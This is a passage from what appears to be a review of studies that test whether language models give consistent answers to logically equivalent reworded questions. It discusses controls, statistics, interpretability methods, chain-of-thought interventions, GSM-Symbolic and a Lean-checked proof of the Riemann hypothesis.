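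Despite these doubts, rearranged premises caused the least disagreement in all six models, and restated conclusions and renamed symbols caused the most. The results don't support ranking those two, since their averages differ by less than a point and renaming was more disruptive for four of the models. The 17-point gap between restated conclusions and rearranged premises is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect a difference in logical difficulty.

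De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, included the missing baseline by counting "no change" as one of eight kinds of change. Across seven models, they found a less uniform pattern. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores especially, while adding a contrasting scenario had more effect on the two Hermes models. But they used only 19 problems, ran each version once, and scored answers by how closely the text resembled a model solution, so these results could easily change in a larger test.

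### Renaming that also removes meaning

Replacing "Ana is tired" with "Clara is bored" changes the words but leaves a sentence people might say. Replacing it with "a has property P" also removes everything a reader knows about people and tiredness. People find such abstract problems harder too, so a higher disagreement rate could come from the lost meaning, the unfamiliar words or the awkward style. Renaming with other everyday words, then with invented words, and finally with letters would show how much each step adds to the disagreement rate. Abstraction alone need not cause a large drop in accuracy, since the 2-SAT puzzles were no harder with lettered propositions than with party guests.

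Renaming all the predicates can also change nearly the whole question, because every sentence has to be translated again from its formula. Any mistake in FOLIO's formulas then ends up in the renamed question, even if the original English was correct. Shuffling the premises avoids this problem because it leaves every sentence intact.

Zhou and colleagues' main example of a renaming failure has this fault. In the original question, a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and such algorithms are supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. Three further premises rule out the last two, so supervised learning is used to train the model, and the tested language model answered True. After renaming, the premise about training becomes roughly that, for all x, if the summarisation model bears relation Pre5 to x, then x has property Pre1. This no longer means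 that the summarisation model was trained with anything. Every other premise is also a conditional about all x, so the premises could all be true even if nothing bore that relation to the model. The conclusion that something does therefore doesn't follow from them.

The language model correctly answered Unknown, explaining that the premises did not guarantee that such a thing exists. Zhou and colleagues count the change in its answer as evidence that it relied on familiar predicate names, but the two questions differ in meaning and the model answered both correctly. The original formula already failed to capture the English sentence.

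Wrong formulas may be common in FOLIO. In Brunello and colleagues' audit, the solver disagreed with 18% of the dataset's labels, but only 8.4% of the labels were wrong. If wrong formulas explain the rest, a model that reasoned perfectly would still change its answer on about a tenth of FOLIO questions after a full retranslation.

### A conclusion about five times five

Adding "or five times five equals one" to a conclusion produced the highest disagreement, reaching 53% for DeepSeek Reasoner. The added clause is false, so "Ben cooks, or five times five equals one" should have the same label as "Ben cooks". But people don't normally ask such questions, and a reader may suspect a trick.

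It also depends on arithmetic that the premises do not state. Suppose they entail that Ben does not cook, so the original label is False. The longer conclusion is then false only if five times five does not equal one. A reader who uses ordinary knowledge will answer False, but one who uses only the premises should answer Unknown. This problem does not arise when the original label is True, because Ben's cooking makes the whole "or" statement true. Separate results for each label would show whether the extra disagreement came from the False questions.

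Negating a conclusion twice adds no outside facts, but it still led to 33.42% disagreement. Awkward wording may also contribute. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 29.5% of these pairs, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 answered both forms correctly in 93.1% of CRTBench's double-negation pairs. CRTBench's questions are much shorter, so the effect of a double negation evidently depends on the question it appears in.

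### An audit that people mostly did not do

Zhou and colleagues estimate that 1.38% of the disagreements are false reports, caused by a bad translation or a misread answer. They sampled 360 of the 4,613 disagreements and had GPT-5.4 compare each altered question with its formula. GPT-5.4 flagged 54. People checked those and confirmed four faulty translations and one misread answer, but nobody checked the other 306. If GPT-5.4 missed a fault in 5% of them, the true rate would be about 5.6%.

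The larger problem is that the audit compared each altered question with its formula, but not with the original English. The renamed question about text summarisation would pass the audit because it matches its formula. Cho and colleagues had people inspect 967 reported failures and judged only 62% to be genuine. Their relations edit words instead of formulas and cover other tasks, so the two rates are not comparable. Still, the contrast is a good reason to have people read a random sample of both versions.

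### Comparing kinds of change fairly

A comparison should start from questions to which every kind of change applies. Some laws, such as De Morgan's, apply only to questions with a particular structure, and those questions may be harder even before they are changed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, shows how comparing different sets of cases can mislead. Doctors seemed to do better on the altered cases than on the full set of originals, but the apparent gain disappeared when both scores covered the same cases.

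The kinds of change being compared must also alter similar amounts of text. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B medical questions paraphrased to change between 5% and 60% of the tokens. The share of changed answers about whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as more tokens changed, although the paraphrases were meant to preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) likewise found that performance worsened as edits of one kind accumulated. In logic questions, renaming all the predicates usually changes far more text than restating one rule.

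Each kind of change therefore needs its own control, a neutral paraphrase that alters about as much text and sounds about as natural. Repeating the original question is not enough. In Yang and colleagues' medical tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a matched paraphrase. Strong effects are still detectable with this control. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male and then swapped the patient's gender, the answer changed 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

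For questions built from formulas, the best control is probably to send the unedited formula through the same translator. The control question will then have the same stilted style and formula errors as the altered question, without the logical change. In the text summarisation example, a faithful translation of the original formula would also have made Unknown the right answer, so the supposed effect of renaming would have disappeared. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning, by contrast, inflates the effect measured in the control and can hide a real effect.

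Suppose a researcher tests one model on 200 questions, each in its original form and in four other versions:

| Version | Words changed | Answer differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates replaced with invented words | 40% | 60 questions (30%) |
| Paraphrase of the same size | 40% | 48 questions (24%) |
| One rule replaced with its contrapositive | 15% | 40 questions (20%) |
| Paraphrase of the same size | 15% | 16 questions (8%) |

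Subtracting the effect of the matching paraphrase leaves a larger effect for the contrapositive than for renaming. The contrapositive's effect falls from 20 points to 12, and renaming's falls from 30 to 6. Before the subtraction, renaming's effect is ten points larger, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points if the flips are independent.

The reversal needs an interval too, and this one is wider because it combines four uncertain rates:

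standard error = √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 200] ≈ 0.056

The effect of renaming minus that of the contrapositive is −6 points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to 5. With the control, there is no longer evidence that renaming is worse, but 200 questions are too few to show that the contrapositive is worse. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, the interval would run from about −11 to −1, which would support that conclusion. These intervals assume that flips of the same question are independent, which they are not. The researcher should therefore resample whole questions, which will usually make the interval somewhat narrower.

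## Finding out why accuracy fell

When a model does worse on altered questions, at least six things could be responsible. The edit may have disabled a shortcut, or the model may have memorised the answer to the original question. The altered question may need harder reasoning, or its wording may allow a second reading. The gold label may be wrong, or the model's answers may simply vary between runs. Each explanation predicts a different result in some further test:

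| Possible cause | Control | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Write down the suspected shortcut and add questions on which it disagrees with the logic | The model's errors match the shortcut's answers, question by question |
| Memorised answer | Make the same edits to published questions and to new ones of similar difficulty | Accuracy falls on the published questions but not on the new ones |
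| Harder question | Test unedited questions that need the same steps as the altered ones | Accuracy on them is just as low |
| Misread wording | Restate both versions in formulas or plainer English | The gap between the versions shrinks |
| Wrong label | Have people trained in logic answer the altered questions without seeing the labels | Their answers agree with the model's supposed errors |
| Random variation | Ask both versions several times | Two runs of one version disagree as often as the two versions do |

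Several causes can contribute to one drop in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 85% of 200 questions right and 65% of the altered versions. Reviewers find that 12 of its answers to the altered versions were right but had been marked wrong, which raises the second score to 71%. The model then scores 74% on unedited questions that need the same steps as the altered ones. Of the original 20-point drop, wrong labels account for 6 points and difficulty for about 11. With 200 questions, chance could easily produce the remaining 3.

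It makes sense to check the labels and repeat the questions first, because label errors and random variation in the answers also distort the other four controls. Reviewers should check the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong, because checking only the wrong ones can only raise the model's score.

The evidence that a model uses a shortcut is strongest when the shortcut predicts the model's individual errors. The program that reads only the then-part of each rule scores about as well as T5-Large on RobustLR. This suggests that T5-Large may use the same shortcut, but many other strategies could produce the same averages. If a model keeps the old answer after the problem changes, that is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because errors with other causes often produce the same answer.

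Controlling for difficulty doesn't rule out shortcuts. If a model does just as badly on unedited questions of the same difficulty, the edit itself did no special harm, but the model may still rely on a shortcut that fails on all hard questions. Raising the reasoning effort doesn't separate the causes either, because extra effort can help with difficult steps, careless reading and unstable answers.

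### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the calculations of a model whose parameters are public. *Fragile Reasoning* (April 2026) did this for three small models, using 677 school arithmetic problems from the public collection GSM8K. The altered versions either renamed the people or wrote the numbers differently, for example "5 dollars" instead of "$5". The table shows the share of pairs that went from right to wrong:

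| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The 63.1% is suspiciously high. It means that Mistral-7B got at least 63.1% of those questions right in their original form and at most 36.9% right after a trivial change of format. A scoring error could produce such a figure. For example, if "5 dollars" in the question led the model to end with "18 dollars" instead of "18", a strict comparison would mark a correct answer wrong. The study also doesn't report repeated runs or how many answers changed from wrong to right, so the net loss of accuracy is unknown.

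The researchers used three methods to trace the failures. All three rely on these models processing text in about 30 successive layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer updates.

The first method, the logit lens, converts the activations after any layer directly into a prediction of the next word, skipping the remaining layers. In Mistral-7B, the predictions for the two versions first differed at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped, and at layer 11.6 when it did not. The other two models showed a similar gap. But this layer only weakly distinguishes individual pairs. Given one flipped pair and one stable pair, using it would identify the flipped one only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using an index of how steadily the difference grew from layer to layer would identify it 56% to 68% of the time.

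At layer 4, the difference between versions was 1.7 times as large in Mistral-7B's flipped pairs as in its stable ones, and by the last layer it was 9.9 times as large. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because the last layer determines the answer and flipped pairs by definition end in different answers.

Activation patching is a more direct test of cause and effect. The researchers ran the model on the altered question but, at one layer, replaced the activations of the changed tokens with those from the original question. If the model then gave the right answer, the failure could be reversed at that layer. Patching reversed 43 of 60 failures at at least one layer in Llama 3 8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers concluded that the failures were localised in Llama and spread throughout the other two models.

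Another possible explanation is that activations in the early layers still mostly encode the individual words, so replacing them there should nearly restore the original question in almost any model. However, "$5" and "5 dollars" can take up different numbers of tokens, and if the positions didn't line up, the patch would have inserted the wrong activations.

The third method, ablation, switches off part of a layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In Llama 3 8B, switching off attention in a single layer restored the right answer for an average of 5.8 different layers per question. Switching off a single MLP did so for about 5. If so many different ablations correct an answer, probably none of them has removed the cause of the error. The model may have been almost evenly split between the right and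 wrong answers, so that many small disturbances could change its answer back. Adding random disturbances of the same size would test this.

Correcting the models permanently was much harder than patching them. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations for original and altered questions and added it to the model's activations. This fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama 3 8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. They take this ranking as support for their division of failures into types, but only one model represents each type.

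These methods are used to find where the processing of the two versions diverges, but that doesn't explain why it diverges. The activations would differ whether the model had memorised the original problem, misread the new one or found it harder.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to logical rules. They trained GPT-2 and small Gemma and DeepSeek models on RuleTaker questions, then swapped activations between rules. In one example, the text said that Dave is happy if he is nice, but they replaced the activations for "happy" with those for "great" from another rule, then asked whether Dave was great. GPT-2's answers followed the swap about half the time in the first layer but only about 5% of the time from layer 6 onwards, so the model had evidently used the then-part by then. This does not show that it used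 the if-part, since a program that ignored every condition could respond the same way.

### Changing the written reasoning

One way to test models that reason in writing is to alter what they have written and let them continue. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (April 2026) did this with small Gemma 3 and Phi-4 models. It uses "logical connective" for words that link the steps of an argument, such as "therefore", "however" and "because", but not for "and" or "or", so this section calls them "linking words". The models were often uncertain which linking word to write. On logic puzzles, Gemma 3 4B was highly uncertain at 40.9% of linking words but only 7.1% of other words.

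The researchers replaced one word in each solution and counted how many correct solutions then ended in a wrong answer. These are the results for deduction problems from the BIG-Bench Hard collection:

| Word replaced | Replacement | Correct solutions that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linking word | Random linking word | 22.8% |
| Linking word | One of the same kind, such as "however" for "but" | 21.7% |
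| Another word the model was unsure of | Random word | 13.0% |

They conclude that reasoning is especially fragile at linking words. The second row makes it doubtful that logic is the reason accuracy fell. "However" means nearly the same as "but", yet replacing one with the other lowered accuracy almost as much as inserting a linking word at random.

Perhaps any change at such a point makes the model start a new attempt, which can itself fail. On ZebraLogic, a set of harder puzzles, inserting a random linking word turned 41.1% of the correct solutions wrong but also corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones. The experiment lacks a control that restarts the model at the same point, with some randomness but without changing the word. If a fifth of the correct solutions still went wrong, the linking word would have had little effect.

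The study also tested ways to help the models choose better linking words. One method explores several continuations whenever a model is uncertain which linking word to use. It raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on 500 ZebraLogic puzzles from 38.8% to 42.0%, but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 53.2% to 52.4%.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, February 2026) suggests that models trained to reason at length are much harder to derail. The researchers interrupted nine open models at five points in their own solutions to problems in mathematics, science and logic. They inserted material such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of a train of thought on another topic. Each model then continued its solution from that point eight separate times.

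Most models nearly always recovered. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them:

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | After five |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |

After an interruption, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Such expressions of doubt seem to help models recover, at least in some cases. When von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after an early digression on an unrelated topic, the share of logic problems that a model solved in most of its eight attempts rose by 20.5 percentage points. Adding it after a wrong step, where there was less room for improvement, raised the share by less than one point.

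Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and often stopped much sooner. Loss of meaning may explain some of the drop, since GPT-5.1 judged only 92% of a sample of the logic paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and mostly counted a model as successful if at least five of its eight attempts were right. Both choices reduce the effect of random variation. The other study included puzzles that Gemma 3 4B solved less than 40% of the time, and judged a single continuation.

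A model's recovery from an inserted error is also limited evidence that it can correct its mistakes on altered questions. An inserted step conflicts with the question, so the model can catch the error by rereading the question. If the model has misread the question itself, it may misread it the same way when it checks.

### Predicting which answers will survive

If a model's activations differ depending on whether it follows the logic or uses a shortcut, they should help predict which of its correct answers will stay correct when the question is changed. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a competition based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Entrants receive a problem and a model that has solved it, and their program must classify the model's answer as "robust" or "spurious" without seeing the altered versions of the problem.

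To make the altered versions, mathematicians write a short program that computes each problem's answer, so the answer is known even when the numbers change. There are seven kinds of change, including rephrasing, renaming, typing errors and irrelevant information. All but one keep the problem solvable. The exception makes it impossible, for example by adding a contradictory premise, and the model should report that there is no solution.

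The proposal gives examples of large drops, each for a single problem:

| Model | Change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% → 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% → 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Renamed | 60% → 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Edit by an expert to mislead the model | 70% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made impossible | 100% → 10% |

The examples show that strong models can fail on altered problems, but not how often they do, because the organisers chose them to illustrate the method. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts per version. If so, the p-value would be 0.37 for a fall from six correct answers to three, and 0.09 even for GPT-5.2's fall from ten to six, so only the largest drops are convincing on their own.

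Entrants can start from two simple methods. A classifier based on the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58.4% of the time (± 7.5 points), and one based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69.2% of the time (± 10.1 points). Guessing would score 50%.

The first of these figures was probably too high. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry from November, found that the classifier averaged 50.1% across all layers. Most of its apparent success came from picking the best layer after seeing the results. When the layer was picked using separate data, the classifier scored 55.2%.

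Their own entry predicts robustness from difficulty. They recorded how long Qwen3.5-4B reasoned about 497 other olympiad problems, then trained the same simple kind of classifier to estimate that length from a model's activations as it reads a problem. If the estimate is short, the entry predicts the answer is robust. It was right on 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 when using the length of the problem text and 18 when always giving the same prediction for each model. On the competition's two hidden sets, it got 10 of 14 and 14 of 21 right, only one and two more than the constant predictions did.

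The 28 correct predictions overstate its accuracy because Ishraq and colleagues used the same 34 cases to decide whether to count easy problems as robust or spurious. On MATH, another set of competition problems, the relation reversed, and easier problems were less robust.

The analysis of the labels is more informative than the score. Whenever two models had labels for the same olympiad problem, the labels agreed (20 out of 20 cases among the four small models). If each model had its own shortcuts, some labels would probably differ. Robustness therefore seems to depend largely on the problem and how the organisers changed it.

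An answer counts as spurious if any of the seven changes lowers accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. Making the problem impossible did this in 43% of cases, far more often than any other kind of change. Surface changes such as renaming did it in 10% or less, though these figures come from only seven problems. A "spurious" label therefore often means that the model failed to notice a contradiction, which is a real fault but a different one from relying on familiar names.

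Models may be more likely to miss contradictions in familiar problems. Ishraq and colleagues inserted contradictions into 177 problems that Qwen3.5-4B could solve, and measured familiarity by how predictable the text was to the model. The model detected 23% of the contradictions in the most familiar fifth of the problems and 39% in the least familiar fifth. Among problems of similar length, the relation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

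They also tested whether Qwen3.5-4B uses the difficulty signal that their classifier detects. Pushing the model's activations in the "harder" direction changed the classifier's estimate but not how long the model reasoned. They tried only one layer and one strength, but the result is a caution for similar work, because information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does.

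### From changed answers to "the model does not reason"

The website of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge asks which AI "truly understands the problem" and which is "faking it". Jiang and colleagues drew a similar contrast when they concluded from their tests of renamed and reworded puzzles that language models were not yet genuine reasoners. The argument behind such conclusions has three steps:

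1. A system that reasons gives the same answer to logically equivalent questions.
2. This model gives different answers to logically equivalent questions.
3. Therefore, this model does not reason.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is true only of a system that never makes mistakes. Someone who adds up a long column of figures twice and gets two different totals has still done arithmetic. A model that follows the rules every time but sometimes makes mistakes will also give different answers to some equivalent questions, and a rewording that adds a step will make mistakes more likely.

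People also fail when the wording changes, as in Wason's card task, and a test that most people fail is a poor way to judge whether something reasons at all. But this argument doesn't apply to a model's failures on questions that people find easy in either form.

A failure may also be confined to one kind of question. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini often failed on contraposition in CRTBench but never on De Morgan's laws. Describing the model as unreliable with contrapositives when it answers at once is more accurate than saying it does not reason, and more useful for fixing the problem.

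A defender of the original argument can reply that reasoning requires generality, so someone who can apply a rule only when it mentions familiar things has not grasped the rule. This is the best argument for giving pure renaming special weight, because a renamed question needs the same steps as the original, and difficulty can't easily explain a failure. But the evidence on pure renaming is mixed. Lettered propositions made the 2-SAT puzzles no harder, and the test that replaced Linda with Bob also changed other details.

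A narrower conclusion is easier to support, for example that Llama 3.3 70B was evidently not solving the 2-SAT puzzles. This doesn't show how the model handles other questions, or how a later model would handle the same puzzles.

### What the proofs of autumn 2026 add

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

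The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check, which found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the formal statement also matters for logic questions, where a formula that misrepresents its sentence can make a correct answer look wrong.

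These proofs show that language models can produce long, valid arguments. The models could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. They also could not have succeeded by guessing a label, because a proof checker accepts only a complete chain of valid steps.

Solving new maths problems still depends partly on memory, because proofs build on earlier results. In June 2026, four AI systems took a test called First Proof, which had ten research-level problems that, Nature reported, were not in their training data. The systems were especially good at finding obscure references, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. A system that solves a new problem can't have memorised the answer, but it may have built the answer from memorised material, as mathematicians do.

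The proofs do not show that a model will reason correctly at the first attempt. A checker rejects invalid steps, so the finished proof does not show how many mistakes came before it. If each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one success. Tests of altered questions usually score a single answer, with no checker to reject mistakes, so a model could help prove a major theorem and still give different answers when a rule is replaced with its contrapositive.

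Human guidance also makes the Riemann proof harder to interpret. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and the result is their joint work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that the model did much more than carry out instructions. The OpenAI results that came from a single prompt are better evidence of what a system can do without an expert guiding each stage.

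Lean also removes one of the difficulties that altered questions are meant to test. Its "or" is always inclusive, and the scope of every "not" is explicit, so a model could succeed in Lean and still misread "or" in an English sentence.

De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code fail to do this. Their objection raises a serious question about what mathematicians want from a proof, but an argument can be valid before anyone understands it. Whether the model that produced the argument would reason equally well about a reworded version of a simple question is a separate matter.

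## How these tests compare with other robustness evaluations

Researchers also test the robustness of language models by putting new numbers into arithmetic problems, shuffling premises, replacing words with synonyms, adding typing errors, or appending instructions that contradict the task. We can compare these tests with connective edits by asking how researchers know the correct answer after the change, and what besides faulty reasoning could cause a wrong one.

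### New numbers in old problems

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), uses arithmetic. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with gaps for the names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times and calculated the answers, so the gold labels are about as reliable as those from a solver. New numbers usually change the answer, so a model that repeats a memorised answer usually gets the new problem wrong.

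Some versions add clauses to the problem. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18.

Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

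Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including four from OpenAI:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

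New names and numbers hardly affected GPT-4o. Some open models lost more, such as Gemma 2 9B, which fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Scores varied less and stayed closer to the originals when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. The extra clauses are a weaker test of robustness because they add steps, which makes the problems harder.

Some figures for open models look wrong. Gemma 7B appears to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, but its instruction-tuned version, which started at 33.0%, is also listed at 25.6%, with the same standard deviation. One figure is probably a copy of the other.

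Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Critics have questioned the paper's statistics and its use of irrelevant clauses.

### Whether the drop was real

Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of variants were more than 12 points apart, even though the sets require the same reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this variation striking. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) replied that chance would produce at least as much variation. If Gemma 2 9B had a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points, probably because some problems are consistently easy for the model and others are consistently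 hard.

When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drop from the originals to the variants was significant, they treated the score on the originals as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.4 points. In an appendix, they accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions that Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, all with under 30 billion parameters. Their analysis lets difficulty vary by template and resamples whole templates. Only eight models showed a significant change in performance, even before correcting for the 20 tests.

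The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals. In one template that Ivanova and colleagues examined, the original problem has 62 toys, but the variants have at least 100. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Another small model, Phi-2, showed no drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned in training, and even these two showed a significant drop with just one of five prompt formats.

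A set of 100 original problems is too small to detect a drop of a few points reliably, so the 12 models with non-significant results may still have been affected. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' figures, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the variants. But all the models answered the same problems, and slightly harder variants would lower every score, so the 22 drops are not independent evidence of memorisation.

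### Clauses that may matter after all

GPT-4o scored 31.8 points lower with the irrelevant clauses than without them, a drop far too large to be due to chance. In one published example, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview deducted the 10%, which is clearly a mistake. But some of the clauses may not have been irrelevant. Another example asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items, and a careful person might do the same, because the question presents the donation as a condition.

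*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the GSM-NoOp test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 problems. Accuracy dropped by about as much as in the original test. However, GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the new clauses irrelevant. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a basketball player's shots turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, and none of the drops was significant.

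The rerun used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so improvements to the model cannot explain why its drop vanished. Ambiguous clauses evidently caused most of the drop in the rerun, and they may have caused much of the original one too. But a language model filtered the clauses, and it may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept 36%, although the drop disappeared with either selection. People should check the clauses before anyone accepts ambiguity as the explanation. o1-mini also got the kiwi problem wrong, even though that problem is not ambiguous.

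### Premises in a different order

Shuffling or repeating premises avoids most disputes about labels, because neither change can affect what follows from them.

Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There’s No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, tested this on problems that take at most three steps. From "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid", for example, it follows that Alice is judgmental. They trained eight open models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 such problems. The test problems came from the same generator and from two others, called rule priority and label priority. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would score 50%:

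| Change to the test problems | Same generator | Rule priority | Label priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Ten repeated premises added | 98.0% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Premises shuffled | 98.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Premises without "or" moved to the start | 97.7% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| New names for Alice | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Colours in place of the other adjectives | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
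| "Or" restated with "if" | 88.8% | 82.9% | 77.8% |

Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar problems, but it depended on where the simple premises appeared. Moving them to the start caused ten times as many errors on the rule priority problems. Training on problems with varied premise positions narrowed the accuracy gaps, but accuracy on the hardest label priority problems fell.

The last three rows compare renaming and restating on one model with the same questions. Renaming had almost no effect. Changing "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" to the logically equivalent "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful" lowered the score by 10 to 21 points. But the model had seen only "or" in this training and had to answer yes or no without writing out any steps. The result is good evidence that a model trained narrowly learns narrow skills, but poor evidence about a general-purpose model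 that reasons before it answers.

Ariyani and colleagues also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without extra training. The model scored at least 99.2% at every difficulty level when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of its few mistakes came from the meanings of words. For example, it treated "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property. Ariyani and colleagues did not test it on the shuffled or repeated premises. In *LGMT*, repeating a premise changed about 16% of the answers of six other models, but an unknown share of those changes was run-to-run variation.

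### Synonyms and sentence structure

Changing the vocabulary of ordinary questions makes it much harder to guarantee that the original answer is still correct. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite three test sets, once with synonyms and once with different sentence structures, such as the passive voice. They then tested 23 models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 with new sentence structures. On SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, scores on a measure of word overlap fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points, respectively.

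They conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. But in one MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow's work, the rewrite changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who knew the theory hesitate. The paper reports no human check of the rewrites, so it is unclear how many technical terms were changed in this way. The synonym rewrites may also have changed more words than the structural rewrites did, and the study doesn't control for this.

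Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, partly because the smallest models already scored near chance. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would give, and fell by 0.9 points.

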